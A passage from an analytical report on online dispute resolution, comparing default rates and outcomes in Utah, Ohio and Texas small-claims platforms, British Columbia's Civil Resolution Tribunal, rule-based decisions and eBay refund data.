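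The Markup used court records to compare West Valley City's cases in the two years before the launch with those from the launch to January 2021. The share ending in default rose from about 43% to 59%. For institutional claimants, such as lenders and other businesses, it rose from 46% to 62%, while for individual claimants it stayed at about one in five. If the overall rate had stayed at 43%, the court would have entered 603 fewer default judgments, which implies roughly 3,800 cases in the later period. Institutional claimants brought 583 of those 603 cases. Five payday lenders brought 83% of all cases.

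In Orem, by contrast, the only other Utah court with enough data to analyse, the default rate fell from 51% to 46% after the court adopted the system in August 2019. In cases brought by the court's most frequent claimant, the payday lender Red Rock Financial, it fell from 72% to 62%. The Markup's data for Orem extend only a year and a half past the launch and include no cases filed in the eleven months before it.

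Deno Himonas, the Utah Supreme Court justice who led the project, had earlier reported much better results. In Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?*, he said the default rate fell from 71% to 54% and the share of defendants who took part rose from 14% to 25%. His starting default rate is 28 points higher than The Markup's, so the two figures must measure different things.

The gap between the two baselines probably depends less on the type of case than on whether the total includes every claim filed or only those the claimant served and pursued. The type of case might explain part of the gap, since Pew Charitable Trusts' *Utah Is Using Data to Drive Debt Litigation Reform* (2022) gives the same figure of 71% for debt cases across Utah in 2019. But The Markup's rate for institutional claimants in West Valley City was only 46% before the launch, so leaving out individuals'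 cases does not close the gap.

Early reports on Utah's online small claims platform were careless in measuring how many defendants responded. Law360's *Utah's Online Dispute Platform Is Streamlining Small Claims* (2019) counted 1,021 claims filed by early April 2019 and 573 returns of service, or 56%, and called this a marked improvement on a response rate of about 15%. But a return of service is the claimant's proof that someone delivered the papers, and it does not show whether the defendant responded. Registration is a better measure. The Resolution Systems Institute, a non-profit that studies court mediation, cites early data showing that 36% of defendants registered. Half of those cases ended in a settlement or with the claimant dropping the claim.

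Participation and defaults can rise together. The table below applies The Markup's default rates and Himonas's participation rates to 1,000 claims, assuming both are shares of all claims filed. The remaining claims lapsed because the claimant never served the papers, gave up or missed the trial.

| Per 1,000 claims filed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Default judgments | 430 | 590 |
| Defendant takes part | 140 | 250 |
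| Claim lapses | 430 | 160 |
| Defaults as a share of all claims | 43% | 59% |
| Defaults as a share of claims that did not lapse | 75% | 70% |

On these numbers, defaults fell as a share of live cases but rose as a share of all cases. This would happen if the online system made it easier for claimants to see a case through. Under the ordinary rules, a lender has to serve the papers at least 30 days before the trial and loses the claim if it does not turn up. Online, it has 120 days to serve them, registers from its office and can ask for judgment on the fifteenth day. An individual suing once may not know to ask for judgment, which would fit the flat default rate in individuals' cases.

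People involved disagreed about this explanation. Chris Peterson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Markup that cheaper debt collection encourages high-interest lenders to use the courts more. Brendan McCullagh, the judge in charge of the West Valley City court, doubted that the system had given claimants much extra incentive and thought they "were doing it anyway", though he accepted that the court had not reduced defaults. The Markup's article gives no count of lapsed claims, so the explanation remains a guess. In Feathers (2022), *ODR data*, the records request behind the analysis, the court also warned that its data list cases with several parties more than once and give outcomes only where available.

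Job losses and disruption during the pandemic may have contributed to the rise in defaults in West Valley City, but they are unlikely to explain it alone. The pandemic covered about ten of the 28 months that The Markup studied there after the launch. It covered a larger share of the Orem data, about ten of 17 months, and defaults fell there. The larger weakness is that neither comparison had a control group of similar cases that stayed on the ordinary track over the same months. When five firms bring most of the cases, a change in one big lender's habits could change the whole court's default rate.

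*NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (National Center for State Courts, 2020) reported fewer in-person hearings, an average time to resolution five weeks shorter for most cases, and frequent use outside court hours. It gave no default rate, although reducing defaults was the first programme objective listed in a summary that the ADR Institute of Canada republished. Extra defaults would produce some of the reported gains, because a case that ends by default two weeks after service needs no hearing and is quicker than one that waits for trial.

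### The Columbus postcard

The Franklin County Municipal Court in Columbus, Ohio, introduced its platform in October 2016, two years before Utah. At first the platform was only for unpaid tax cases brought by the city's income tax division. The court enclosed a postcard about the website with each summons. Defendants could use the website to offer a lump sum, propose instalments or dispute the debt, and the city attorney's office would reply. Using it was optional. If defendants ignored the postcard, the ordinary case went ahead and they could still come to the trial.

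Prescott and Sanchez studied about 9,000 closed cases filed between January 2016 and November 2017. Because other small claimants could not use the platform, their cases could serve as a control group, which Utah lacked. The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the cases that got the platform and subtracts the change in the cases that did not. The subtraction is meant to remove anything that affected the whole court, such as a new magistrate or a bad winter. These are the estimated chances of a default:

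| | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| City tax cases (platform available) | 48.0% | 30.7% | −17.3 |
| Other small claims (no platform) | 53.0% | 50.1% | −3.0 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −14.4 |

The last digits differ slightly because the published figures are rounded. When Prescott and Sanchez also adjusted for the defendant's gender, neighbourhood income and whether the defendant was a business, the estimated fall shrank to 8.8 points. Much of that change came from dropping the roughly one in five cases that lacked this information, rather than from the adjustment. They found little sign that the effect varied with neighbourhood income, a question relevant to stratified justice, but they did not publish those results.

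The method works only if the two kinds of case would otherwise have changed in the same way, or if the researchers can correct for the difference. Much of the estimated effect here comes from that correction. In the study's raw counts, defaults in tax cases fell from 886 of 1,815 closed cases (48.8%) to 733 of 1,616 (45.4%). The rate in other small claims stayed at 46.7%, so the uncorrected estimate is a fall of about 3.5 percentage points.

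The larger estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the month and year of filing and for a separate time trend in each group. In effect, the model projects where the default rate in tax cases was heading and measures the drop from there. Prescott and Sanchez had less than ten months of pre-launch data for that projection. They acknowledge that without the time adjustments the effect is much smaller and only weakly significant. They also tested what would happen if all the cases still open at the end of the study had ended in default, or if none had. They found a fall in both tests, though a weaker one in the second.

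Low usage is another reason to doubt the 14.4-point figure. Only 134 of the 2,205 eligible defendants, about 6%, ever used the platform. Ninety of their cases had closed by the end of the study, 20 of them in default. Even if the other 70 defendants would all have defaulted without the platform, this would lower the default rate among the 1,616 closed tax cases by only 4.3 points. Any additional effect must have come through defendants who never logged in.

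Prescott and Sanchez call this puzzling and advise caution. They suggest that the postcard itself may have made the court seem more approachable, or may have prompted people to negotiate in other ways. This is worth knowing because a postcard costs far less than a platform. A court could test it by sending postcards to a random half of defendants and giving all of them access to the same platform.

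The claimant was also unusual because a single public office handled every negotiation. A payday lender may be less willing to bargain. The court picked tax cases partly because the city's tax division had told it that some taxpayers did not dispute the debt and only wanted to pay in instalments. An independent evaluation is also desirable because Prescott has a stake in the company that runs the platform and Sanchez managed the court division that introduced it. The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms* (2022) reports the court's own published figures, which show defaults in tax cases falling from 54% to 44%, but without a comparison group. The Markup also requested results from about 80 court agencies. Only 19 supplied any, and those varied widely.

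A fall of 3 or 4 points in defaults seems a reasonable reading of the Columbus data. A much larger fall is possible, but that estimate depends on the model. Unlike in Utah, tax cases in Columbus took longer to close once the platform was available, by about 14 days, as one would expect if people negotiated instead of defaulting. This result did not hold up well when Prescott and Sanchez included the open cases. A court that judges its online system by speed would count the longer cases as a failure.

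### Notice after the answer in Texas

*Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases* (Shestowsky and Shack, 2022) evaluated a pilot in one court in Collin County, near Dallas, from September 2019 to August 2020. The court handled claims of up to $10,000 and told both parties they had to use the platform before trial. But it sent this notice only after a defendant had filed an answer, so the notice never reached the people most likely to default.

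| Stage | Cases | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 2,148 | 100% |
| Defendant filed an answer | 698 | 32% |
| Court uploaded the case to the platform | 341 | 16% |
| At least one side did something online | 170 | 8% |
| Both sides did something online | 81 | 4% |

Both sides used the platform in 81 cases, which is 24% of those uploaded but only 4% of all claims. Staff said answered cases most often failed to reach the platform because the court had no email address for one side. For roughly the first half of the pilot, the court could not upload a case if an address was missing. The pandemic also closed the courthouse from mid-March to June 2020, and officials delayed publicising the platform because of its technical problems.

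Few litigants seem to have known about the requirement. Only one of the ten who answered a survey remembered receiving any information about the programme, and none had used it. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the programme's low usage.

The platform suited some of those who reached it. In 70% of the cases that both sides handled online, the defendant had no lawyer, and 72% of the activity took place outside court hours. Of these cases, 73% were resolved before trial, about the same share as cases that did not use the platform. Shestowsky and Shack conclude that wider use would probably settle cases about as well as in-person mediation. However, people who answer a lawsuit and then log in may be more willing to settle than others.

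The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about whether ODR reduces defaults. Shestowsky and Shack recommend including a clear notice with the summons, as Columbus had done three years earlier.

### The penalty for not registering

| Court | Main claimants | When defendants learn of the website | If they do not use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Valley City and Orem, Utah | Payday lenders | With the summons | The claimant can ask for a default judgment after 14 days |
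| Franklin County, Ohio | The city tax office | With the summons, on a separate postcard | They can still come to the trial |
| Collin County, Texas | Businesses and others claiming debts | After they have answered | They can still come to the trial |

Of the jurisdictions The Markup examined, only Utah allowed a default judgment solely because a defendant had not registered. Elsewhere, the system was voluntary or the court scheduled an ordinary hearing. In Columbus, about 94% of eligible defendants never used the platform and were no worse off for it. In Utah, early figures showed that 64% did not register, which exposed each of them to a default judgment.

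The penalty cannot fully explain West Valley City's results, because Orem had the same rule and its defaults fell. But the rule turns any earlier fault in the process into a lost case. A defendant who misses a badly placed instruction in Columbus loses the chance to negotiate from home, while in Utah she can lose part of her wages.

A penalty has some merit. Voluntary platforms attract few users, and Utah's 36% registration is six times the rate in Columbus, although the cases differ. A deadline may prompt people who would otherwise ignore the papers. Misti Brunelle, who owns Action Rent to Own, told The Markup that hardly anyone had come to court under the old system and that defendants could now settle during a lunch break, sometimes for as little as $10 a month. This benefits the borrowers who log in, but her company's default rate in West Valley City rose from 49% to 65%, so most of the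 people it sued did not benefit.

Utah excuses people for whom going online would be an undue hardship. By April 2019, only six of the 573 defendants for whom the court had proof of service had asked to be excused. Law360 described opt-outs as remarkably low. The registration figures make it hard to believe that this was because nearly everyone could use the website. A person who misses the instruction to register will also miss the instruction on how to be excused.

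### Safeguards before a default judgment

Clearer court papers are the cheapest safeguard. Butler and colleagues recommended that information about the online system be the first thing a defendant sees, and that the court shorten the web address and add a QR code. These changes help defendants who have received the summons and are willing to act. A QR code saves them from typing the address, but they have to trust it. The Utah courts' website now opens with a warning about scam texts that pose as court messages and demand payment through links or QR codes. A court should therefore print its phone number beside the code so that suspicious defendants can check that it is genuine.

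Improving the court papers does not help defendants who never receive them, and Pew Charitable Trusts lists missing notice among the reasons Utah defendants do not take part. Utah asks claimants for the defendant's email address if they know it. The court could email a reminder before entering a default, which might reach defendants whose papers did not arrive, but the email addresses lenders hold may be as out of date as the postal addresses.

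An ordinary hearing for anyone who does not register would protect more people, because it works whatever their reason for staying offline. The summons could tell defendants from the start to register by one date or come to court on another, which is in effect what Columbus did. The hearings would take up court time. West Valley City entered roughly 2,200 default judgments in the 28 months after the launch, so listing all those cases would have meant about 80 hearings a month. Many would last only a minute or two because nobody would come, and the court had listed every case for trial before 2018. Hearings would not solve the problem, since the old default rate was 43%, but they would stop the website from adding to it.

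Requiring proof of the debt is the only one of these safeguards that helps a defendant who never responds. In Utah's online track, a judge still signs the default judgment. Iron County Justice Court's form, *Order Granting Default Judgment*, refers to the claimant's sworn statement, the proof of service and the motion for judgment, and records that the time for registering has passed. None of these is independent evidence that the defendant owes the sum claimed. The National Center for Access to Justice's *Top Recommendations for Reform in Utah* scores the state's consumer debt laws and practices at 14 out of 100.

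Pew Charitable Trusts recommends that Utah require proof before a default judgment. This rule would affect debt buyers most, since they may have bought an account without the supporting paperwork. A payday lender suing on its own loan can usually produce the contract, so the rule would probably have made little difference to Thompson. It would also fail to catch errors that don't appear in the claimant's records, such as the missing $600 payment in the Massachusetts example.

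A court therefore needs both proof, to screen out claims that the claimant cannot support, and a hearing, to learn facts that only the defendant knows. Reopening a default judgment is a weaker protection, since a Utah defendant normally has only 15 days from the judgment to ask for it.

### What Utah has changed since 2022

Utah issued a new summons on 12 February 2022, 17 months after the Arizona researchers reported their findings. It had a shorter web address, a QR code and the court's phone number, but The Markup noted that the packet still first mentioned the online system on the third of its five pages. The State Justice Institute's *Utah Pilots ODR in Select Courts for Small Claims Caseload* says that evaluators from the National Center for State Courts had advised Utah to use the Arizona findings before taking the platform statewide. By March 2022, the platform was already running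 in 29 courthouses.

In late 2026 the official guide still told defendants to register within 14 days "or you will lose automatically". This slightly overstates the rule, since the claimant has to ask for the judgment, but The Markup found dozens of cases in which payday lenders had asked as soon as the deadline passed. The guide now lists 48 courts that use the system. It also gives the small claims limit as $20,000, up from about $11,000 during the pilot, so missing the deadline can now cost defendants much more.

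The guide is clearer than the papers Thompson received. It breaks registration into three short steps and links to the form for people who have a disability, no internet access or difficulty with English. But the website rejects people for small mismatches. A defendant must type her name exactly as it appears on the summons, even if the claimant misspelled it, and must choose the right court from a list that includes separate courts for Salt Lake City and Salt Lake County. A system that already has her case number could accept a near match and prompt her to confirm the details.

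Utah's public statistics do not show whether the new summons worked. Utah Courts' *Justice Court Clearance Rates* lists a 92% rate for small claims in Salt Lake County in the year to June 2026, but has no default or registration rates. A clearance rate is the number of cases closed as a percentage of those filed, so a default judgment raises it as much as a trial does. The Markup's figures for West Valley City, which stop in January 2021, appear to be the latest public measure of how often people there lose without responding. Utah's court administrators have released case records to outside researchers before. Comparing the same records from the months before and after February 2022, by type of claimant, would be a first test of the new summons.

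## Automating the steps around a human decision

In 2016, the Canadian province of British Columbia opened the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a separate public body designed to handle disputes online, instead of adding a website to an existing court. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000 and disputes over condominiums, vehicle accidents, societies and co-operatives, and intimate images shared without consent. Software sorts people's problems, supplies forms and carries messages, but a human member of the tribunal makes every binding decision. The tribunal's record therefore shows how far online dispute resolution can get by automating everything except the decision.

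### The stages of a claim

Suppose a homeowner paid a contractor C$900 for a fence he never built. She starts with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous questionnaire on the tribunal's website. Based on her answers, it gives her information about her rights and a template letter to the contractor. If the letter doesn't resolve the dispute, the Explorer gives her the correct application form. The Explorer is an older kind of software called an expert system, and the tribunal's vice chairs approve its content.

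She then files a claim. Filing cost C$125, plus C$100 if the case needed a decision, according to HiiL's *The Case of British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022), a case study by the tribunal's former chair, Shannon Salter. Once the contractor receives the notice, he must respond by a deadline. If he does not, she can ask for a default decision, in which a tribunal member will generally assume he is liable.

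If he does respond, they can negotiate in private messages on the tribunal's platform. If that fails, a case manager on the tribunal's staff helps them look for a settlement, and a tribunal member can turn any agreement into an enforceable order. If they don't settle, they upload their evidence and arguments, and a member decides, usually on the written material alone but sometimes after a video hearing. The homeowner has to enforce the order herself through the courts.

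The tribunal leaves the expensive step until after the cheap ones. In most kinds of case, it also refunds the fees if the parties settle during negotiation or with the case manager's help.

### People who use the Explorer and never file

In the year to March 2025, people used the Explorer 35,146 times and filed 8,806 applications, about one for every four uses. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) suggests that many of the people who did not apply resolved their disputes independently. Some surely did, since a good template letter can be enough to get a refund. But the figures do not show how many, because the Explorer is anonymous and the tribunal does not know what happened to anyone who closed the page.

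The tribunal also compares the number of uses with the number of claims, and neither is a count of people. One person may go through the questions three times before filing one claim. People responding to a claim are also told to start with the Explorer. If 5,000 of them used it once each, they would account for almost a fifth of the 26,340 uses that did not lead to a claim, even though their disputes had not been resolved.

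The ratio also varies too much between types of problem for the tribunal's explanation to be the whole story.

| Type of problem, 2024/25 | Explorer uses | Applications | Applications per 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 20,596 | 5,737 | 28 |
| Condominiums | 6,776 | 977 | 14 |
| Injury claims from accidents between April 2019 and April 2021 | 1,780 | 1,338 | 75 |
| Accident benefits and responsibility | 3,970 | 451 | 11 |

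People who use the Explorer and do not file a claim have not necessarily solved their problem. Condominium owners do not file in 86% of cases, compared with 25% for people with the older injury claims, probably because people open the Explorer for different reasons. A lawyer handling an injury claim may only want the form, while a condominium owner may be checking whether a neighbour is allowed to keep a dog.

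Some users leave because the Explorer does not help them. Sykes, Foulkes and colleagues (2021) surveyed 49 of the tribunal's users. According to Jeagal's summary, *Survey finds British Columbia’s Civil Resolution Tribunal improves access to justice*, three-quarters found the Explorer at least slightly effective, but 43% said the information did not help with their problem, and 27% had a problem that it did not cover. People who gave up at the Explorer were probably less likely to be in the survey.

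National data show that people commonly avoid the formal system, but not that doing so solves their problems. *Navigating Access to Justice Pathways* (2022) cites the Canadian Legal Problems Survey, in which 87% of people with a serious problem took some action to resolve it. Only 47% contacted the other side, and far fewer went to a court or tribunal.

The tribunal could cheaply find out what happened to users' problems. The Explorer's last page could invite users to give a phone number or email address, and three months later staff could ask a sample of them whether they had solved the problem, dropped it or were still pursuing it. Those who agreed would not be typical of all users, but their answers would be better evidence than the number of people who left.

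### How the disputes ended

The tribunal closed 6,928 disputes in 2024/25, more than two-thirds of them small claims.

| How the dispute ended | All disputes | Small claims |
|---|---|---|
| Settled or withdrawn | 3,740 (54%) | 2,196 (47%) |
| Final decision by a tribunal member | 1,598 (23%) | 1,081 (23%) |
| Default or non-compliance decision | 1,097 (16%) | 1,044 (22%) |
| Tribunal refused to accept or resolve the claim | 493 (7%) | 394 (8%) |
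| Total | 6,928 | 4,715 |

The first row combines people who got what they wanted with people who gave up. The Civil Resolution Tribunal says many applicants withdraw after reaching an agreement, which is plausible, since an applicant who has been paid does not need a formal order. In one month in mid-2026, its statistics listed 232 small claims as withdrawn and, separately, 22 as resolved by agreement. The accuracy of the official settlement rate therefore depends almost entirely on why people withdrew, which the statistics do not show. The tribunal could find out by adding one question to the withdrawal form, asking whether the other side had paid, agreed to something or done neither.

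Defaults are much less common at the tribunal than in the American debt courts. Defaults ended 56% of the Massachusetts debt cases, while 22% of the tribunal's small claims ended in either a default or, less often, a non-compliance decision, which is made when a party breaks the tribunal's rules or orders. Some of that gap must come from the kind of case, because the tribunal's small claims include disputes between customers and tradespeople as well as debts, but the published totals do not separate lenders from other claimants. The trend within the tribunal is better evidence. The combined share of default and non-compliance decisions has fallen from 39% in 2018/19, and the tribunal says it has worked to get more people to respond. However, most of the fall came early, and the share has stayed between 22% and 25% for the past three years.

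Monthly default figures need more caution. Default and non-compliance decisions made up 35% of closed small claims in the same month of mid-2026, but 7% in October 2025, when a strike had left few staff at work. Swings of that size probably reflect which cases staff were working through rather than how respondents behaved.

### The wait for a person

The average time to resolve a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 208 the next year and 277 in 2024/25. The median, which a few very slow cases cannot distort, was 217 days. For small claims it was 198 days, compared with 57 in Salter's case study. The tribunal blames rising demand and a budget that did not keep up. New disputes had grown by 66% in three years. By March 2025, 8,044 disputes were open, about 14 months of work at that year's rate.

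These averages understate the wait for someone who wants a ruling, because they include claims that ended early by withdrawal or default. Lopez, the tribunal's current chair, tells parties in *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do* that a typical small claim that does not settle can take about two years. About six months of that is a wait for a tribunal member after both sides have submitted everything.

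The backlog has kept growing since the annual report. One month's statistics from mid-2026 showed 9,874 open disputes. Part of the increase came from the strike of 22 September to 27 October 2025, which cut the number of disputes closed in October by about 55%, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025). But even with staff back at work, the tribunal received more new disputes (906) than it closed (848) in that mid-2026 month.

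Automating the early steps did not remove the need for people. Salaries and benefits made up 83% of the tribunal's spending in 2024/25. Each dispute cost C$2,109 on average, and fees covered about 4% of the tribunal's costs. The tribunal cannot break the average down by type of claim, though it says small claims generally cost less. Convenient filing may also have added to the queue by bringing in claims that people would once have dropped. Bringing in those claims improves access to justice only if somebody eventually decides them.

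The delay is an obvious argument for letting software draft decisions, but it is also an argument for hiring more members. The tribunal issued 1,598 final decisions in a year with 15 to 18 full-time members, or roughly 100 each. At that rate, a six-month wait means about 800 disputes are waiting for a member. Clearing them would take eight members one year and cost about C$1.3 million in starting salaries, or 9% of the annual budget. This is a rough estimate that leaves out support staff and the earlier queues. Still, a government that says only automation can fix such a delay should first explain why it will not pay for more members.

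A long wait also strengthens the debtor's bargaining position. A contractor who owes C$900 loses little by letting two years pass, while a homeowner who needs the money may accept C$500 now, which the tribunal would count as a settlement.

### What the participants say

The tribunal surveys its users every month and publishes yearly totals. The first column of results below comes from the 2021 survey, as reported by HiiL.

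| Question | 2021 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you recommend the tribunal? | – | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| Did its information prepare you for dispute resolution? | 89% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| Was the process easy to understand? | 82% | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| Were the online services easy to use? | 80% | 83% | 86% | 83% |
| Were the staff professional? | 96% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
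| Did the tribunal treat you fairly throughout? | 91% | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| Did it handle your dispute in a timely manner? | 84% | 67% | 60% | 51% |

The two questions about ease count "neither easy nor difficult" as a favourable answer, so the share who called the online services easy is lower than 83%. The clearest change is the fall in ratings for timeliness, which matches the tribunal's records of longer waits. Perceived fairness fell much less, so people seem able to resent a delay and still think the staff treated them properly.

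The 2024/25 column is based on 487 replies to about 11,000 invitations, a response rate of 4%. Nobody knows whether the 96% who did not answer were less content. If only 60% of them felt fairly treated, the figure for everyone invited would be about 61% instead of 80%.

Applicants, the people who bring claims, gave 71% of the replies, and respondents gave 20%. Suppose that 90% of applicants and 50% of respondents felt fairly treated. Excluding representatives, the overall figure would be 81%, very close to the real result. It would be 70% if applicants and respondents had replied in equal numbers. The tribunal could publish the two groups' answers separately at no cost.

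The people whose experience matters most to the argument about unequal justice are the least likely to appear:

- Respondents who defaulted do get invitations, at least in principle, but someone who never saw the notice is unlikely to answer a survey about the process.
- Applicants who gave up also get them, but the seven questions do not ask why they withdrew.
- People who used the Explorer and never filed get no invitation, because the tribunal does not know who they are.

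About 71% of those who replied had a degree, and 94% mostly spoke English at home. The published background questions cover language, education, region and device, but not income, so the survey cannot show whether poorer users felt they were treated worse.

Monthly results are weaker still. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* for December 2025 had 44 responses. If these were a random sample and half called the process timely, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/44), or about 15 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A change between two such months would have to exceed about 21 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

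The margins of error in the other months are no better. The April 2026 survey had 56 responses and a margin of 13 points, and the August 2026 survey had 28 responses and a margin of almost 19. Both posts still reported that satisfaction "remains strong in most areas". The formula for the margin also accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that everyone was equally likely to answer, which is not true here. Pooling twelve months, as the annual report does, reduces the margin to 4 or 5 points but does not fix that problem.

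The comments are more useful than the monthly percentages because they can reveal faults that a designer missed, though they can't show how common a complaint is. One person in December wanted to upload evidence in bulk, and another in August asked for more human contact.

### How winning colours the answers

People who like the result tend to rate the process more highly. In the survey by Sykes and colleagues, 13 people had also been through the province's courts. They preferred the tribunal, and the reason they gave most often was that they liked the outcome (62%, or about eight people), so not all of their satisfaction can be credited to the website. They had also volunteered for the survey, which was open to the public, according to a recruitment post by Ewart.

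The tribunal's own survey partly avoids this problem. In disputes heading for a final decision, the tribunal invites people to take the survey while the case is still being prepared, so they answer without knowing who will win. Their answers therefore can't show whether they found the decision fair. In default cases, people already know the outcome when they are invited, and the applicant has usually won.

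*Online Dispute Resolution for Post-Judgment Family Law Cases* (Shestowsky and Shack, 2022) is a small evaluation of a programme in Ottawa County, Michigan, for parents who disagreed about custody, visits or child support after a court had ruled. The Friend of the Court, the office that handles such disputes, let parents exchange written messages with each other and a caseworker. Parents who could not agree could ask for a hearing before a judge.

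The researchers paid people to take part and sent their own follow-up invitations. They got usable replies in 26 of 60 eligible cases. This 43% response rate was about ten times the tribunal's. They also surveyed parents who had been offered the platform but had not used it.

| | Used the platform | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated fairness | 16 | 8 |
| Average fairness rating, out of 7 | 4.63 | 2.88 |
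| Share giving a rating of 6 or 7 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Share with little or no satisfaction with the outcome | 56% | 57% |

Users were four times as likely as non-users to give a high rating for fairness, but only eight users and one non-user did so, and the difference in average ratings was not statistically significant. The two groups also differed from the start, because caseworkers kept some of the most hostile parents off the platform and other parents chose not to register. The same problem affects the programme's most impressive result. Parents reached agreement in 59% of the disputes handled online and 11% of those where they declined the platform. The gap was smaller, 53% to 27%, when the comparison was with disputes that went through ordinary mediation or informal talks, and it could have been due to chance.

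Among the 16 platform users, satisfaction with the outcome and perceived fairness had a correlation of 0.71, meaning that roughly half the variation in one was associated with variation in the other. The eight users who reached at least a partial agreement rated their trust in their caseworker at an average of 6.6 out of 7, while the five who did not gave an average of 4.4. This does not prove that a good result causes good ratings, because a good caseworker could have produced both the agreement and the trust. Still, a programme could raise its fairness score by attracting easier cases, without treating anyone better.

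Even with a response rate of 43%, the sample over-represented cases in which parents reached agreement. These made up 42% of the surveyed cases, compared with 32% of all eligible cases.

Winners will accept almost any procedure. According to Tyler, a fair process should make losers more willing to accept the result, but a court can't tell whether it did if the survey averages both groups' ratings together. A court that wants to learn from its survey should therefore publish the losers' ratings separately and compare them with ratings from people who lost similar cases in person.

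### Do the safeguards reach people?

The tribunal offers its services by phone, mail, email and video, and in person at 65 government service offices, but over 99% of participants go online. This could mean that nearly everyone can manage the website, or that people who can't never become participants. If the figure applies to applicants, fewer than 90 of them a year used another route, little more than one for each office. The other channels are still worth keeping, because they cost little when idle and people without internet access have no substitute. Since so few people use them, the tribunal has reason to ask defaulting respondents whether they knew about them.

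Responding to a claim is free online but costs C$25 on paper, so the fee falls on people who may have had no choice but to use paper. A court that treats offline access as a safeguard should charge the same for both.

The phone line is probably more useful as a help desk for people who are already online. Respondents to the monthly surveys praised it in several comments, and one wrote in January 2026 that it was easy to reach a human. Too little support caused problems in the Michigan programme. It was not yet open to people with visual impairments or limited English, and one caseworker estimated that about 30% of clients had trouble with the platform at some point. Some found it hard to use on a phone, which was the only way 71% of users had logged in.

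Fee waivers are among the tribunal's best safeguards. People on low incomes can usually get one without sending in documents, which matters because paperwork deters many from claiming help. Without one, the homeowner with the C$900 claim would pay a quarter of that amount in full fees, at the rates quoted in 2022. However, a waiver does not shorten the wait, and it does not help a respondent who already had no fee to pay.

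The tribunal welcomes people who help a party with tasks such as filling in a form, but parties must generally represent themselves, except in vehicle accident disputes. The Legal Education Foundation's *How do lawyers feel about British Columbia’s Civil Resolution Tribunal?* explains that the tribunal may allow a lawyer, relative or friend to represent a party. The general rule stops a lender from sending a lawyer against an unrepresented debtor, but the lender's employee may still have handled 200 similar claims. Sykes and colleagues recommended letting legal clinics and volunteer lawyers represent people, and providing guides to help users through the process. That would help the weaker side most, provided that the tribunal did not allow companies' lawyers on the same terms.

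Free telephone interpretation removes a barrier that the Michigan programme left in place, but respondents must still recognise that an English notice is important and call about it. A sentence in several languages on the first page, giving the phone number and the deadline, would make the service much easier to find.

The tribunal began testing with advocates early in its design. Salter writes that the team first spent a lot of time among lawyers and technologists guessing what users would want. It then tested the prototype mainly with advocates for people with low incomes, disabilities, mental health problems or little English, and later with the general public. Utah commissioned its tests after its platform was running. Advocates can spot many problems at once because they have seen hundreds of clients struggle, but they mostly know people who found an advocate. Tests should also include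 people who have recently defaulted, whom the tribunal could recruit from its roughly one thousand default decisions a year.

Finally, the tribunal publishes most of its final decisions in searchable form, free online. This narrows the repeat player's advantage, because a first-time respondent can look up how members treated a similar debt. Outsiders can also check whether similar cases get similar results. But the published record leaves out default decisions, settlements and refusals to resolve a claim, so researchers can examine the reasoning in contested cases but not the 1,009 cases in which a respondent lost without filing a response. For those cases, the tribunal could publish data, with names removed, on the type of claimant, the amounts claimed and awarded, how the notice was delivered and whether anyone later asked to cancel the decision. In 2024/25 it approved 73 of 83 such requests,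 generally because the respondent had never received the notice.

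## Deciding by fixed rules

British Columbia's tribunal had people make the decisions. A rule-based system automates that step too. It tests the recorded facts against fixed conditions and issues the order that follows. The order is correct only if those facts are true and the rule matches the law.

A rule for the debt case in Massachusetts might have three lines:

1. Check that the claimant has filed a credit agreement in the defendant's name.
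2. Check that the last recorded payment was less than six years before the claim.
3. If both are true, order the defendant to pay the balance on the claimant's statement.

Suppose the woman in the example signed the agreement and last paid three years ago. The bank never recorded her $600 payment, so the statement shows a balance of $1,800 when she owes $1,200. The software applies the rule correctly but orders her to pay $1,800 because the stated balance is wrong.

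A rule can also fail when every recorded fact is true. If a bankruptcy court had cancelled another defendant's debt, the software would still order him to pay, because none of these three lines checks for bankruptcy. A missing condition harms everyone in the same position until someone rewrites the rule, whereas a lost payment harms only one person. Suppose the records are wrong in 5% of cases and the rule overlooks something important in another 3%. Even if the software worked exactly as designed, it would get 8,000 of every 100,000 claims wrong.

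A magistrate can make both mistakes, but she can also ask a question that isn't on the form. A court that replaces her with fixed rules loses that ability but gains a procedure that treats identical inputs identically and that it can publish in full. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how much the parties disagree about the facts.

### Refunds on eBay and PayPal

When a buyer complains that a parcel never came, the marketplace already has most of the facts: the listing, the payment and usually the carrier's tracking record. A simple rule could refund the buyer if the seller cannot show a delivery scan. Neither side made the scan, so it is better evidence than a debt buyer's database, though it doesn't show whether a thief took the parcel from the doorstep. A marketplace also has more control than a court over which disputes it receives. Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel explain that eBay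 designed its Resolution Center around the typical disputes between its buyers and sellers.

Colin Rule, who ran online dispute resolution for eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011, gives first-hand support for Vos's figure of 60 million eBay disputes a year. His *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2013) reports the same number for the systems his team built and calls it many times the volume of the American court system, but compares it only with the 294,336 civil cases filed in federal district courts in one year. California's courts alone received over 2.8 million traffic and other minor infraction cases in 2023–24, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Online Infraction Adjudication and Ability-to-Pay Determinations* (2025).

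The National Center for State Courts attributes both this total and the 90% resolved without human intervention to online retailers in general, not just eBay.

Rule's evidence on people who lost is more useful. His team took several hundred thousand buyer accounts that were active in a particular month. For each, it divided spending in the three months after that month by spending in the three months before.

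| Buyers | Later spending as a share of earlier spending |
|---|---|
| Filed no dispute | About 108% |
| Filed a dispute, all outcomes together | About 114% |
| Reached agreement with the seller | About 117% |
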